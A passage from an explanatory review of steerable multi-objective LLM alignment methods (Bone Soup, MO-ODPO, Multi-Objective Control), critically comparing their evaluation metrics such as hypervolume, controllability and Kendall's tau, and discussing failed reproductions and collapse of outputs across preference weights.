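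Going beyond the trained models makes Bone Soup worse than ordinary merging near the ends of the sweep. With all the weight on r₁, Bone Soup lands at about (1, 0.06) in the toy example, where r₁ is −0.87. Ordinary merging returns the model trained on r₁, which scores the maximum of 0. Over a sweep in steps of 0.1, ordinary merging comes closer to the optimum when the weight on r₁ is 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Bone Soup does better than ordinary merging at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and no merge could do better than Bone Soup at 0.4 and 0.6. Xie and colleagues prove a general result for a simple family of quadratic rewards, which guarantees Bone Soup's advantage only for a middle range of weights, from about 0.14 to 0.86 when β is 0.6.

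Real training can differ from the toy example in ways that favour Bone Soup, even at the ends of the sweep. On a question-answering task, training on a single reward was less stable than training on a mixture and drifted faster from the starting model, which triggered an early stop. A model trained on a mixture ended up with higher factuality than one trained on factuality alone.

### The six scores

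A small invented sweep shows how the scores work. It has four settings and two objectives.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |

Both rewards are lower at 0.6 than at 0.4. The next table gives the six scores for this sweep. N is the number of settings, rᵢ is the reward vector at setting i, dᵢ is the distance from rᵢ to the nearest other reward vector, and d̄ is the average of these distances.

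| Score | Definition | Value here | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | area that the reward vectors dominate, measured from a reference point | 11 | higher |
| Inner product | (1/N) Σ wᵢ·rᵢ | 2.95 | higher |
| Controllability | share of pairs of settings in the right order on every objective | 0.83 | higher |
| Length of front | number of reward vectors that no other vector in the sweep dominates | 3 | higher |
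| Sparsity | (1/(N − 1)) Σ ‖rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁‖² | 4 | lower |
| Spacing | √((1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²) | 0.41 | lower |

The *hypervolume* is the area covered by the rectangles drawn from the reference point, here (0, 0), to each reward vector, with overlaps counted once. In this sweep the rectangles form a staircase with an area of 1×4 + 2×3 + 1×1 = 11. The vector (2, 2) adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside the one for (3, 3). With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

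The *inner product score* averages the last column of the sweep. It measures the quantity a maximising model should maximise, but a model can score highly without responding to the weights. A model that returned (3, 3) at every setting would score 3.0, slightly more than the model in the table.

The *length of front* is 3 because (3, 3) dominates (2, 2). The count excludes a vector only if another vector in the same sweep dominates it, so a model can have a full-length front and still be far worse than another model at every setting.

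*Sparsity* is the average squared distance between neighbouring settings, here (5 + 2 + 5)/3, and *spacing* is the standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour distances. Low values are meant to indicate a smooth, even front, but a model that gives the same answers at every setting scores 0 on both, the best possible result. Xie and colleagues caution that better fronts tend to be wider, which raises both numbers. They use these two scores only when the main scores are very close.

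If the same four vectors came from the opposite settings, so that a helpfulness weight of 0.8 produced (1, 4), the hypervolume, length of front, sparsity and spacing would stay the same. The inner product score would fall to 2.05 and controllability to 0.

### Which pairs controllability compares

Xie and colleagues define controllability as

C = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ 1[sign(wᵢₖ − wⱼₖ) = sign(rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ) for every objective k]

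where the sum runs over all i ≠ j, wᵢₖ is the weight on objective k at setting i, rᵢₖ is the reward for that objective, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. So the score compares every setting with every other one, and not just with its neighbours. In the small sweep, five of the six pairs pass. The pair 0.4 and 0.6 fails because the weight on helpfulness rises while the helpfulness reward falls. A single objective out of order is enough to fail a pair.

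A sweep of eleven settings has 55 pairs, and only 10 are neighbours. Most of the score therefore comes from settings that are further apart, which are easier to put in order. A model that swapped two neighbouring settings and got everything else right would still score 54/55, or 0.98.

This score measures whether an agent's results move in the same direction as the weights, regardless of how much they move. Over the five weights in the fishing example, the timid agent scores 1.00 even though its wood total barely changes. The maximising agent scores at most 0.80, because it does one thing at weights 0.1 and 0.3 and another at 0.7 and 0.9, and the formula counts ties as failures.

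Ties cause more trouble with three objectives. When two settings put the same weight on an objective, the formula requires exactly equal average rewards for that objective, which will almost never happen with a language model. This affects 660 of the 2,145 pairs in the three-objective grid that Xie and colleagues use, which has 66 settings in steps of 0.1. Even a model that responded sensibly to every setting could score no more than about 0.69. Xie and colleagues present their three-objective results only as plots, so the problem doesn't affect their published scores, but anyone reusing the formula would have to change it.

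### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested three tasks. For the assistant task, they used Llama-2 7B, the questions in HH-RLHF, and the same three scorers for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as in the Rewards-in-Context experiments. In the second task, Llama-2 7B wrote one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts, which two reward models scored for faithfulness and general human preference. The third task was long-form question answering with T5-large, a smaller and older model from Google, on 500 test questions. Its reward models detect errors of factuality, relevance and completeness, and score a passage +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one.

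With two objectives, the weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes eleven settings. The baselines for the Llama-2 tasks were Rewarded Soups, multi-objective decoding (which combines the models' token probabilities) and Rewards-in-Context (which puts target scores in the prompt).

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Controllability | Length of front | Sparsity | Spacing |
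|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.70 | 0.84 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| | Multi-objective decoding | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.24 | 2.11 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Helpful, humorous | Rewarded Soups | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| | Multi-objective decoding | 1.09 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
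| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.24 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Faithful, preferred summaries | Rewarded Soups | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| | Multi-objective decoding | 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 1.23 | 2.03 | 0.82 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| | Bone Soup | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

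Bone Soup has the highest hypervolume and inner product score on both assistant pairs. Part of this lead comes from an extra step, which moves the merged model further from the starting model by an amount tuned on validation data. In a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness, this step improved the front. The step could also be used with Rewarded Soups, but Xie and colleagues don't report trying that.

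Bone Soup's results for Rewards-in-Context contradict the original ones. Yang and colleagues found that its curve lay outside that of Rewarded Soups on both assistant pairs, with the same base model, dataset and scorers. In Bone Soup, Rewards-in-Context has less than half the hypervolume of Rewarded Soups on helpfulness and harmlessness. Xie and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning produce differently shaped fronts, but this doesn't explain why the order reversed between the two papers. Each group's own method came out ahead, and differences in how carefully each group trained the other methods could easily matter as much as the methods themselves.

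On question answering, Bone Soup's lead over Rewarded Soups was smaller. Its hypervolume was 0.35 against 0.28 for factuality and relevance, 0.86 against 0.82 for completeness and relevance, and 0.20 against 0.17 for factuality and completeness. These figures are for β = 0.6, which Xie and colleagues chose by training for a fifth of the usual steps at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and comparing hypervolumes. After full training for factuality and completeness, 0.8 did slightly better, with a hypervolume of 0.21 and a higher inner product score and controllability, although they describe 0.6 as the best value. The choice of β made little difference overall, and Bone Soup stayed ahead of Rewarded Soups when they repeated the training with other random seeds.

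### When controllability stops separating methods

Controllability is 1.00 in eight of the twelve rows above and in eight of the fifteen question-answering results. Multi-objective decoding and Bone Soup both score 1.00 on all three pairs in the table, so this score doesn't show which of them responds better to its weights. Their inner product scores differ, but those scores depend on how high the rewards are as well as how well they match the weights.

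A more extreme case is the comparison with MODPO, a method from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that trains a separate model for each setting. Xie and colleagues ran it at five settings. On helpfulness and harmlessness, MODPO and Bone Soup both scored 1.00 for controllability, but MODPO's inner product score was −0.57 and Bone Soup's was 2.00. MODPO's rewards moved in the right direction at every step but were much lower than Bone Soup's. Five settings also give only ten pairs, which makes a perfect controllability score easier to reach.

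A score below 1.00 can indicate a problem that the length of front does not. Rewarded Soups has all eleven points on its front for helpfulness and harmlessness, yet its controllability is 0.84 because nine of the 55 pairs failed. When neither of two points dominates the other, one has more helpfulness and the other more harmlessness. So, ties aside, in those nine pairs the setting with more weight on helpfulness gave the less helpful and more harmless result. Each of the eleven results is a reasonable trade-off, but a user changing the weights would sometimes move the wrong way along the front.

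Small drops in the score mean less than large ones. On factuality and completeness, Bone Soup scored 0.93 and Rewarded Soups 0.98, a difference of three pairs. The two rewards changed little across that sweep, so noise in the averages over 500 questions could have reversed a few pairs.

### Higher hypervolume with lower controllability

On summaries, Rewards-in-Context has a higher hypervolume than Bone Soup, 1.23 against 1.12, although its controllability is only 0.82 and just 6 of its 11 points are on the front. This is possible because hypervolume depends only on the points on the front. The five dominated points don't lower it, however badly they match their weights, and the other six reach a region that Bone Soup doesn't. In the plots from Xie and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context reaches a faithfulness reward of about −0.2, while the other methods stay around −0.5 or lower. On the preference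 reward, the other methods reach about 1.0 and Rewards-in-Context about 0.6. Yang and colleagues had already suggested that their method's advantage in faithfulness came from its starting model.

At each of the five settings off the front, different weights would have given the user a summary that was better on both objectives. Controllability reflects this because every dominated point fails in at least one pair. Ten pairs failed in total.

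Rewards-in-Context also had the higher inner product score, 2.03 against 1.89. It was therefore the better method on average for someone who reads the weights as instructions to maximise a weighted sum, despite the disorder. Someone who wants each change in the weights to have a predictable effect would prefer Bone Soup. Xie and colleagues call controllability the most important aspect of the task, but that judgement depends on what they want the weights to do, and the scores can't show whether it is right.

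The hypervolume gap between two regions also depends on the reference point, which the paper doesn't specify. Measured from (0, 0), a model at (4, 2) has a hypervolume of 8 and a model at (2, 3) has 6. Measured from (−4, 0), they have 16 and 18, so the order reverses. A lead of 1.23 to 1.12 between methods in different regions might not hold with another reference point. The scale of the inner product scores is also unclear. In the plot for summaries, Bone Soup's faithfulness rewards are all negative and its preference rewards don't go much above 1, so their weighted average couldn't be 1.89. The rewards must have been converted somehow first, so only comparisons between methods on the same pair of objectives make sense.

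### The GPT-4 comparison

Bone Soup's training used the same reward models that produced these scores. As a further check, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Bone Soup with Rewarded Soups on the question-answering task. GPT-4 saw the question and one answer from each method, and graded both answers from 1 to 10 on either factuality or relevance. Bone Soup got higher grades across the range of weights.

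This supports the claim that Bone Soup's answers are better, since GPT-4 played no part in its training. But it covers only one of the six pairs of objectives and one rival method. The instructions to GPT-4 also discouraged equal grades, which can make a negligible difference visible, and included a request not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement. Showing each pair in both orders would have been a stronger safeguard, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

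The comparison provides little evidence about control because it compares two methods at the same weights. Testing control would mean grading one method's answers at different weights and checking whether factuality rises with its weight. The controllability formula would work on GPT-4's grades as well as on rewards, but Xie and colleagues didn't report that calculation. They also didn't have people judge the answers, which they list as a limitation. We therefore don't know whether a reader would notice any difference between answers written at weights of 0.6 and 0.7, even for the methods that scored 1.00.

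## MO-ODPO: when the outputs do not spread as the weights move

A model can put its results in the right order and still barely change its answers as the weights change, like the timid agent in the fishing example. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) looked for results that also spread out. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains one model that takes the preference weights in its prompt. The results spread well in their experiments, but hardly at all when another group tried the method on a different model.

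### One training step

MO-ODPO is an online version of DPO, the pairwise training method that Controllable Preference Optimization also adapts. "Online" means the model writes the pairs itself during training, so they reflect its current behaviour.

1. Draw preference weights at random and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write them before the question, for example "Helpfulness: 0.3, Harmlessness: 0.7".
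3. Have the model write two answers, and score both on every objective. The reward models read the question without the weights.
4. Label the answer with the higher weighted sum as the better one.
5. Update the model with the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the current model's probability for an answer, and π₀ is the starting model's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the worse one does.

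The weights come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to draw random non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The version used here has a single parameter, the concentration α, which controls where the draws fall. At α = 1, all weightings are equally likely. Lower values favour the extremes and higher values favour equal weights, as these figures for two objectives show (before rounding).

| α | First weight between 0.4 and 0.6 | Either weight above 0.9 |
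|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.2% |

With two objectives, rounding leaves only eleven possible weight settings. Gupta and colleagues tested the model at the same eleven, so their sweep can't show how it handles weights it wasn't trained on.

Each label records only which of two answers is preferred, but the label switches at different weights for different pairs, so the model can learn gradual behaviour. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.6. A leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and trails by 0.3 on harmlessness, so it is preferred whenever the helpfulness weight is above 0.3/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.43. In general, if one answer leads by a on the first objective and trails by b on the second, the label switches when the first objective's weight is b/(a + b). A pair's labels at weights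 of 0.6 and 0.7 differ only if its switching point lies between them.

### Two benchmarks, judged from plots

Gupta and colleagues trained XS and XXS, two small versions of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model. The first benchmark used HH-RLHF questions with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, the model summarised Reddit posts. One reward measured summary quality and favoured fuller summaries, while the other measured whether the post supported the summary and favoured shorter ones. The researchers rescaled all rewards to roughly 0 to 1.

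Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, and a model that, like MO-ODPO, received the weights in its prompt but was trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. A fourth baseline merged two models, each trained on one objective with online DPO. MO-ODPO's front lay outside the fronts of all the baselines except the merged DPO models. The merged models reached the highest reward on each single objective and had a very wide front, but Gupta and colleagues judged their trade-offs to be worse because each model did poorly on the objective it hadn't been trained for.

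Gupta and colleagues cited the even spacing of MO-ODPO's eleven points along its front as evidence that the model was steerable. They described the reinforcement-learning version's front as less steerable but gave no numerical score for spacing, so the size of the difference is unknown.

They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger Google model, compare 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with answers from each baseline, at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). They showed each pair in both orders and kept only verdicts that were the same both times, which the GPT-4 comparison for Bone Soup apparently did not do. A method won a question if its answer was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3–15% higher than the baselines', with the smallest lead over the reinforcement-learning version. Gupta and colleagues say this confirms both quality and steerability, but it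 supports only quality, because a model that wrote the same excellent answer at both settings could win every comparison.

The published example doesn't show much steering either. Asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. At 0.2 it declined and mentioned fines and prison. The reinforcement-learning model changed more, from suggesting a fake résumé to refusing flatly, although most people would prefer the MO-ODPO model's answers.

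### How a model collapses

Gupta and colleagues saw two kinds of failure when they varied α. On the summaries, a high α made the results bunch around one point on the front, which is the usual sense of collapse. On HH-RLHF, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, so its results formed two clusters.

Lee and colleagues attribute the bunching to the labels. The DPO loss depends only on which of the two weighted sums is larger, not by how much, so the model can learn from a change in the weights only when it changes which response is labeled as preferred.

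One cause is a starting model whose answers barely differ on one of the objectives. If answer A leads by 0.30 on helpfulness and trails by 0.01 on harmlessness, the preference label switches at a helpfulness weight of 0.03, so A is preferred at ten of the eleven settings. If A leads on both objectives, the label never switches. Training on many such pairs favors the same answers at almost every weight, so the model can ignore the weights in its prompt with little or no increase in loss.

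The other cause is a difference in scale between the rewards. If helpfulness scores typically differ by 1 and harmlessness scores by 0.1, most labels switch when the helpfulness weight is near 0.09, and above that weight helpfulness decides nearly all of them. Rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1 is meant to prevent this, but it equalises only the overall ranges. A few outlying scores can stretch one reward's range so far that typical answers to the same question get almost the same rescaled score.

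*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) instead standardises each reward across a group of answers to the same question. This raised the hypervolume of its method, LambdaMix, on all four models tested, for example from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. The same fix wouldn't work for MO-ODPO. With only two answers in a group, standardising makes every gap the same size, so every label that can switch does so at a weight of exactly 0.5, and the model would get identical labels at 0.6 and 0.9.

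Their experiments also show that using a newer model doesn't solve the problem. LambdaMix trains an adapter (a small set of added parameters) for each objective and mixes the adapters in proportion to the weights. One baseline put the weights in the prompt. The *span* in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest average reward over eleven settings. A *reversal* is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its reward falls.

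| Qwen3.5-9B | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Helpfulness reversals | Harmlessness reversals | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3 | 2 | 0.776 |
| LambdaMix | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.874 |

The prompted model's spans are less than a fifth of LambdaMix's, yet its hypervolume is only 11% lower. A tight cluster of good results can dominate most of the area that a long front does, so hypervolume is a poor way to detect collapse. The prompted model does seem to have responded weakly to its weights, since it had fewer reversals than the roughly five in ten steps that random ordering would give.

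Span is a better warning sign, but noise alone makes it positive. For a model that ignores its weights, the span over eleven settings averages about 3.2 standard errors. A model whose results form two distant clusters can also have a large span with no results in between.

### The failed reproduction

Lee and colleagues wanted MO-ODPO as a baseline for MAESTRO. They had no code they could run, so they wrote their own version for Llama-2-7B and trained adapters instead of the whole model. They kept the original prompt template, pair labelling and loss, and rescaled the rewards as Gupta and colleagues had done. They tried three learning rates, three values of α (0.5, 1 and 1.5) and two values of β. The questions came from the BeaverTails dataset and mostly invite harmful answers.

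The results stayed bunched together for both harmlessness against helpfulness and humour against helpfulness. Training for up to four epochs (passes through the data) moved the cluster towards slightly higher rewards without spreading it out. On Gupta and colleagues' summaries, by contrast, the spread was small after one epoch and grew considerably with further training.

Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of spread to their setting rather than to the method. They note that the original work trained a larger model for longer, updated all its parameters and got a wide Pareto front. They infer that the spread depends mainly on how steerable the starting model is, and they leave MO-ODPO out of their main comparison.

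This is a fair way to treat someone else's method, but the explanation is only partly convincing. Gupta and colleagues also got a strong front from the smaller XXS model, which counts against size as the main cause. More importantly, MAESTRO produced wide fronts on both pairs of objectives with the same Llama-2-7B and the same kind of adapters. Llama-2-7B could therefore learn to follow weights in a prompt, at least when the training used the size of the rewards and the prompt described each objective. MO-ODPO's training ignores the size of the reward gap, and its prompt gives only the objectives' names and weights. The collapse seems to come from combining this method with this starting model, and a user with a similar model is likely to have the same problem.

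Nobody has directly tested the explanation about labels. Sampling pairs of answers from the starting model and counting how many labels change between weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would test it. The 26% agreement between the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers suggests that most labels could change, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether the two answers in a pair were to the same question. Scorers can disagree strongly across different questions even if two answers to any one question are nearly identical.

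### Which weights to train on

The best α was 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.7 for the summaries. Raising α made the model more steerable on HH-RLHF but less steerable on the summaries.

Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained their own model with fixed values of α (0.5, 1 and 5), using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. For harmlessness against helpfulness, α = 5 worked best. For humour against helpfulness, it worked worst and the front collapsed, while α = 0.5 restored it. Since the reversal appears under two training methods, it probably has more to do with the objectives than with DPO.

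One possible reason is that strongly conflicting objectives make the extremes easy to learn, so the model needs training on balanced weights. When the objectives overlap more, weights near the middle call for almost the same answer, and the model can learn how the weights should change its answer only from extreme ones. Neither group tested this explanation.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) found the same sensitivity in *Conditional Language Policy*. Their method keeps some separate parameters for each objective and mixes them according to the weights, and they also tried putting the weights in the prompt. Lee and colleagues report that the prompt version was particularly sensitive to the training distribution and steered better when that distribution was narrower. This matches the HH-RLHF result but not the one for summaries, so training near the middle isn't a safe general rule. Gupta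 and colleagues add that combining the prompt with separate parameters improved steering in *Conditional Language Policy*.

Developers have to tune α for each new set of objectives by training several models and looking at their fronts. Other methods avoid a fixed choice. LambdaMix begins training at equal weights and gradually widens the range, and MAESTRO shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

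### Dents in the front and uneven steps

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, divides the failures on helpfulness and harmlessness into two kinds. The *optimization gap* arises when the objectives pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions during training, which fragments its behaviour across settings. The *geometric gap* comes from the training goal, a weighted sum that can't reach some parts of the front. Fixing only one gap was not enough in the paper's experiments.

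The geometric gap applies to dents like the one in the earlier three-option example. The table lists the weighted sums of three such points at three weights on the first objective.

| Point | Rewards | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 9) | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | (9, 1) | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Point 2 lies on the inner side of the straight line between points 1 and 3. The midpoint of that line, (5, 5), has a weighted sum of 5 for any weights. This is also the average of the sums at points 1 and 3, so at least one of them must score 5 or more. Point 2 always scores 4, so no choice of weights will select it.

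A different rule can select point 2. It takes 9 as the best attainable score on each objective, multiplies each point's shortfall by the weight, and chooses the point whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 4 for points 1 and 3 and 2.5 for point 2, so the rule picks point 2. However, a model trained this way would score lower on the inner product measure, because point 2's weighted sum is 4 when 5 was available.

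A dent may not be visible in average rewards. Suppose the three points are three possible answers to one question, equally likely under the starting model, and training includes the usual drift penalty with β = 1. At equal weights, the ideal model gives answers 1 and 3 a probability of 42% each and answer 2 a probability of 16%. Its average rewards are about (4.8, 4.8), so it looks balanced on a plot, even though 84% of its answers are one of the two extremes, 1 or 3.

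A front without dents can still give uneven results. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis, who showed that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points. If point 2 moves out to (5.2, 5.2), the front is nearly straight, and point 2 wins only when the first weight is between 0.475 and 0.525. In a sweep of eleven settings, the results jump from one end of the front to the other, with five at point 1, one at point 2 and five at point 3. If point 2 moves further out, to (8.5, 8.5), the front has a sharp corner there, and point 2 wins at all nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9.

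So a perfect maximiser can produce either pattern that Gupta and colleagues call collapse, and evenly spaced outputs don't reliably show that a model is maximising the weighted sum. On HH-RLHF, the shape of the front can't fully explain their two clusters, because the same model and rewards gave evenly spaced results with a different α.

When a model's results bunch together across weight settings, training a separate model at each setting helps show how much spread is possible. Lee and colleagues did this for two summary rewards that hardly conflicted. MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every setting, but the separately trained models also spread only slightly, so there was little trade-off to make between the rewards. On BeaverTails, by contrast, MAESTRO's wide fronts show that the collapsed MO-ODPO model could have responded much more to its weights.

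## Multi-Objective Control: rank correlation and unseen weights

Gupta and colleagues judged from plots whether MO-ODPO followed its weights, whereas He and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the weights and the results for Multi-Objective Control, their method from the fish-and-wood task. They then tested the trained model at weights that were not on its training list. It scored perfectly in almost every two-objective test, but a perfect score is easier to reach than it looks, and the new weights were never far from the training weights.

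### A weighted sum and a penalty

He and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on questions from HH-RLHF, with the same three scorers as Rewards-in-Context and eleven weight settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training maximises

c₁(w·J) − c₂ max(0, MSE(r, w) − φ)

J contains the ordinary RLHF goal for each objective, so w·J is the weighted sum that MORLHF also maximises. In the second part, the penalty, r contains the average rewards after normalisation, MSE is the mean squared gap between those rewards and the weights, and φ is a tolerance of 0.1. c₁ and c₂ add up to 1, and the algorithm chooses them for each example to make the combined update as small as possible, because in theory such an update either improves both parts or is zero. An approximation keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary RLHF, and one 48-gigabyte GPU was enough.

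The penalty compares rewards with weights, so the scale of the rewards matters a lot. He and colleagues use

normalised reward = (reward − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1

with a running mean and standard deviation. An average answer gets 1, and an answer two standard deviations below average gets 0. Since no weight exceeds 1, the penalty never asks for an answer that is better than average. At weights of (0.5, 0.5) its target is one standard deviation below average on both objectives, and at (1, 0) it is average on one and two standard deviations below on the other. As in Rewards-in-Context, a weight of zero becomes a request for a bad score.

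The weighted sum opposes the penalty. Suppose the model's normalised rewards are (1, 1) and the weights are (0.7, 0.3). The weighted sum pushes the rewards up with strengths 0.7 and 0.3, while the penalty pushes them down in proportion to their excess over the weights, which is 0.3 and 0.7. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the net effect is to raise the first reward and lower the second by the same amount. The weighted sum alone would raise both, so the penalty can spread the results out.

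It allows a good deal of imprecision, though. A model that returned normalised rewards of (0.5, 0.5) regardless of the weights would receive no penalty at seven of the eleven settings, those from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Turning points into an order

*Kendall's tau* compares two orderings by looking at every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both orderings rank it the same way and discordant if they disagree. With n items,

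τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

Weights for two objectives have an obvious order, but points in a plane don't. He and colleagues order the points by angle. They draw a line from a fixed reference point, (−2, −2), to each reward vector and measure how far the line has turned away from the second objective's axis:

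angle = 90° − arctan((r₂ + 2) / (r₁ + 2))

The more a result favours the first objective, the larger the angle. Here is an invented sweep with five settings.

| Weight on harmlessness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 18.4° |
| 0.25 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 33.7° |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50.2° |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.0° |
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 72.6° |

Of the ten pairs, only 0.5 and 0.75 are the wrong way round, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

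That overstates how well this model follows the weights. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.25 made the answers less harmless as well as less helpful, yet the angle-based score counts the pair as concordant because helpfulness fell much further. The controllability score from Bone Soup, which requires every objective to move the right way, would pass only six of the ten pairs. The two scores can differ only when one result dominates the other, in which case Bone Soup's score always fails the pair and the angle-based score may pass it.

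For dominated pairs, whether the order counts as correct also depends on the reference point. With (−4, −1.5) instead of (−2, −2), the pair 0.5 and 0.75 is ordered correctly, two other pairs are ordered incorrectly, and τ drops to 0.6. The choice of reference point matters less for a model whose results all lie on its front, since any point below and to the left of them gives the same order.

### Results for two objectives

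He and colleagues compared their method with Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and MORLHF, though they tested MORLHF at only five settings (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1). Besides tau and hypervolume, they reported the *mean pairwise distance*, the average distance between two reward vectors in the sweep.

| Objectives | Method | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
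| Humorous, helpful | Multi-Objective Control | 1.00 | 14.18 | 1.44 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 6.69 | 1.26 |
| | MORLHF | 1.00 | 6.77 | 1.06 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 6.10 | 1.01 |
| Harmless, helpful | Multi-Objective Control | 1.00 | 10.22 | 1.60 |
| | Rewards-in-Context | 0.91 | 9.26 | 1.36 |
| | MORLHF | 1.00 | 9.05 | 1.11 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 0.96 | 8.91 | 1.02 |

Multi-Objective Control does not significantly outperform all the baselines on tau, although He et al. write that it does. MORLHF also scores 1.00 on both reward pairs, and Rewarded Soups averages 0.98, with one pair out of 55 in the wrong order. Only Rewards-in-Context is clearly behind, with an average of 0.85.

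The p-values, 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ for Multi-Objective Control and 0.017 for MORLHF, differ only because the two methods were tested on different numbers of settings. A p-value here is the probability that a random ordering would give a tau at least as far from zero. Of the n! possible orderings, one is perfect and one is exactly reversed, so a perfect score always has p = 2/n!. That is 2/120, or 0.017, for MORLHF's five settings and 2/39,916,800, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, for Multi-Objective Control's eleven. The test only rules out that the weights have nothing to do with the order, so a model like the timid fisherman, whose wood total hardly changes, would pass it just as easily.

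The p-values help check how many settings were included. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context has a tau of 0.91 and a p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Without ties, eleven settings can't produce that tau, since the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.93. Ten settings with two discordant pairs produce both reported numbers. According to He and colleagues, this baseline used the same settings as their own method, so one result is probably missing.

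Tau also varies a lot between training runs of the same method. Rewarded Soups got nine pairs wrong in the Bone Soup experiments, which would give it a tau of about 0.67. He and colleagues found a tau of 0.96 for Rewarded Soups with the same base model, dataset and scorers.

### How far the results spread

Mean pairwise distance detects a weakness that tau misses, because it is low when a model's rewards change only slightly with the weights. However, it can favour a model that reaches only the two extremes over one that covers the whole range. Eleven points spread evenly along a straight front of length L have a mean pairwise distance of 0.40L, but this rises to 0.55L if they bunch into two clusters at the ends. Testing fewer settings also raises the score, and an even spread at MORLHF's five weights gives 0.48L. If the fronts are straight and evenly covered, the harmless–helpful results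 span about 4.0 units for Multi-Objective Control, 2.5 for Rewarded Soups and 2.3 for MORLHF. Multi-Objective Control's lead over MORLHF is then larger than the published figures suggest.

The evidence for Multi-Objective Control is therefore mainly its wide front and its hypervolume, and much less its tau. Its hypervolume lead over the next best method is 10% on harmlessness and helpfulness, and more than double on humour and helpfulness. The comparison with MODPO is less convincing. He and colleagues give MODPO a hypervolume of 3.75 on harmlessness and helpfulness, but they trained it at only one setting, (0.5, 0.5), to save computing power, and one point can't cover the area that eleven do. If the front were a quarter circle, the best single point would cover 64% of the area under it.

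Karouzos and Aletras, an outside group, got much narrower results when they reimplemented Multi-Objective Control as a baseline for LambdaMix and measured its span. With Qwen3-4B, its spans were respectable at 0.577 for helpfulness and 0.296 for harmlessness, compared with LambdaMix's 0.787 and 0.319. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, its spans were no wider than those of the baseline with the weights in its prompt, and that baseline's spans were less than a fifth of LambdaMix's.

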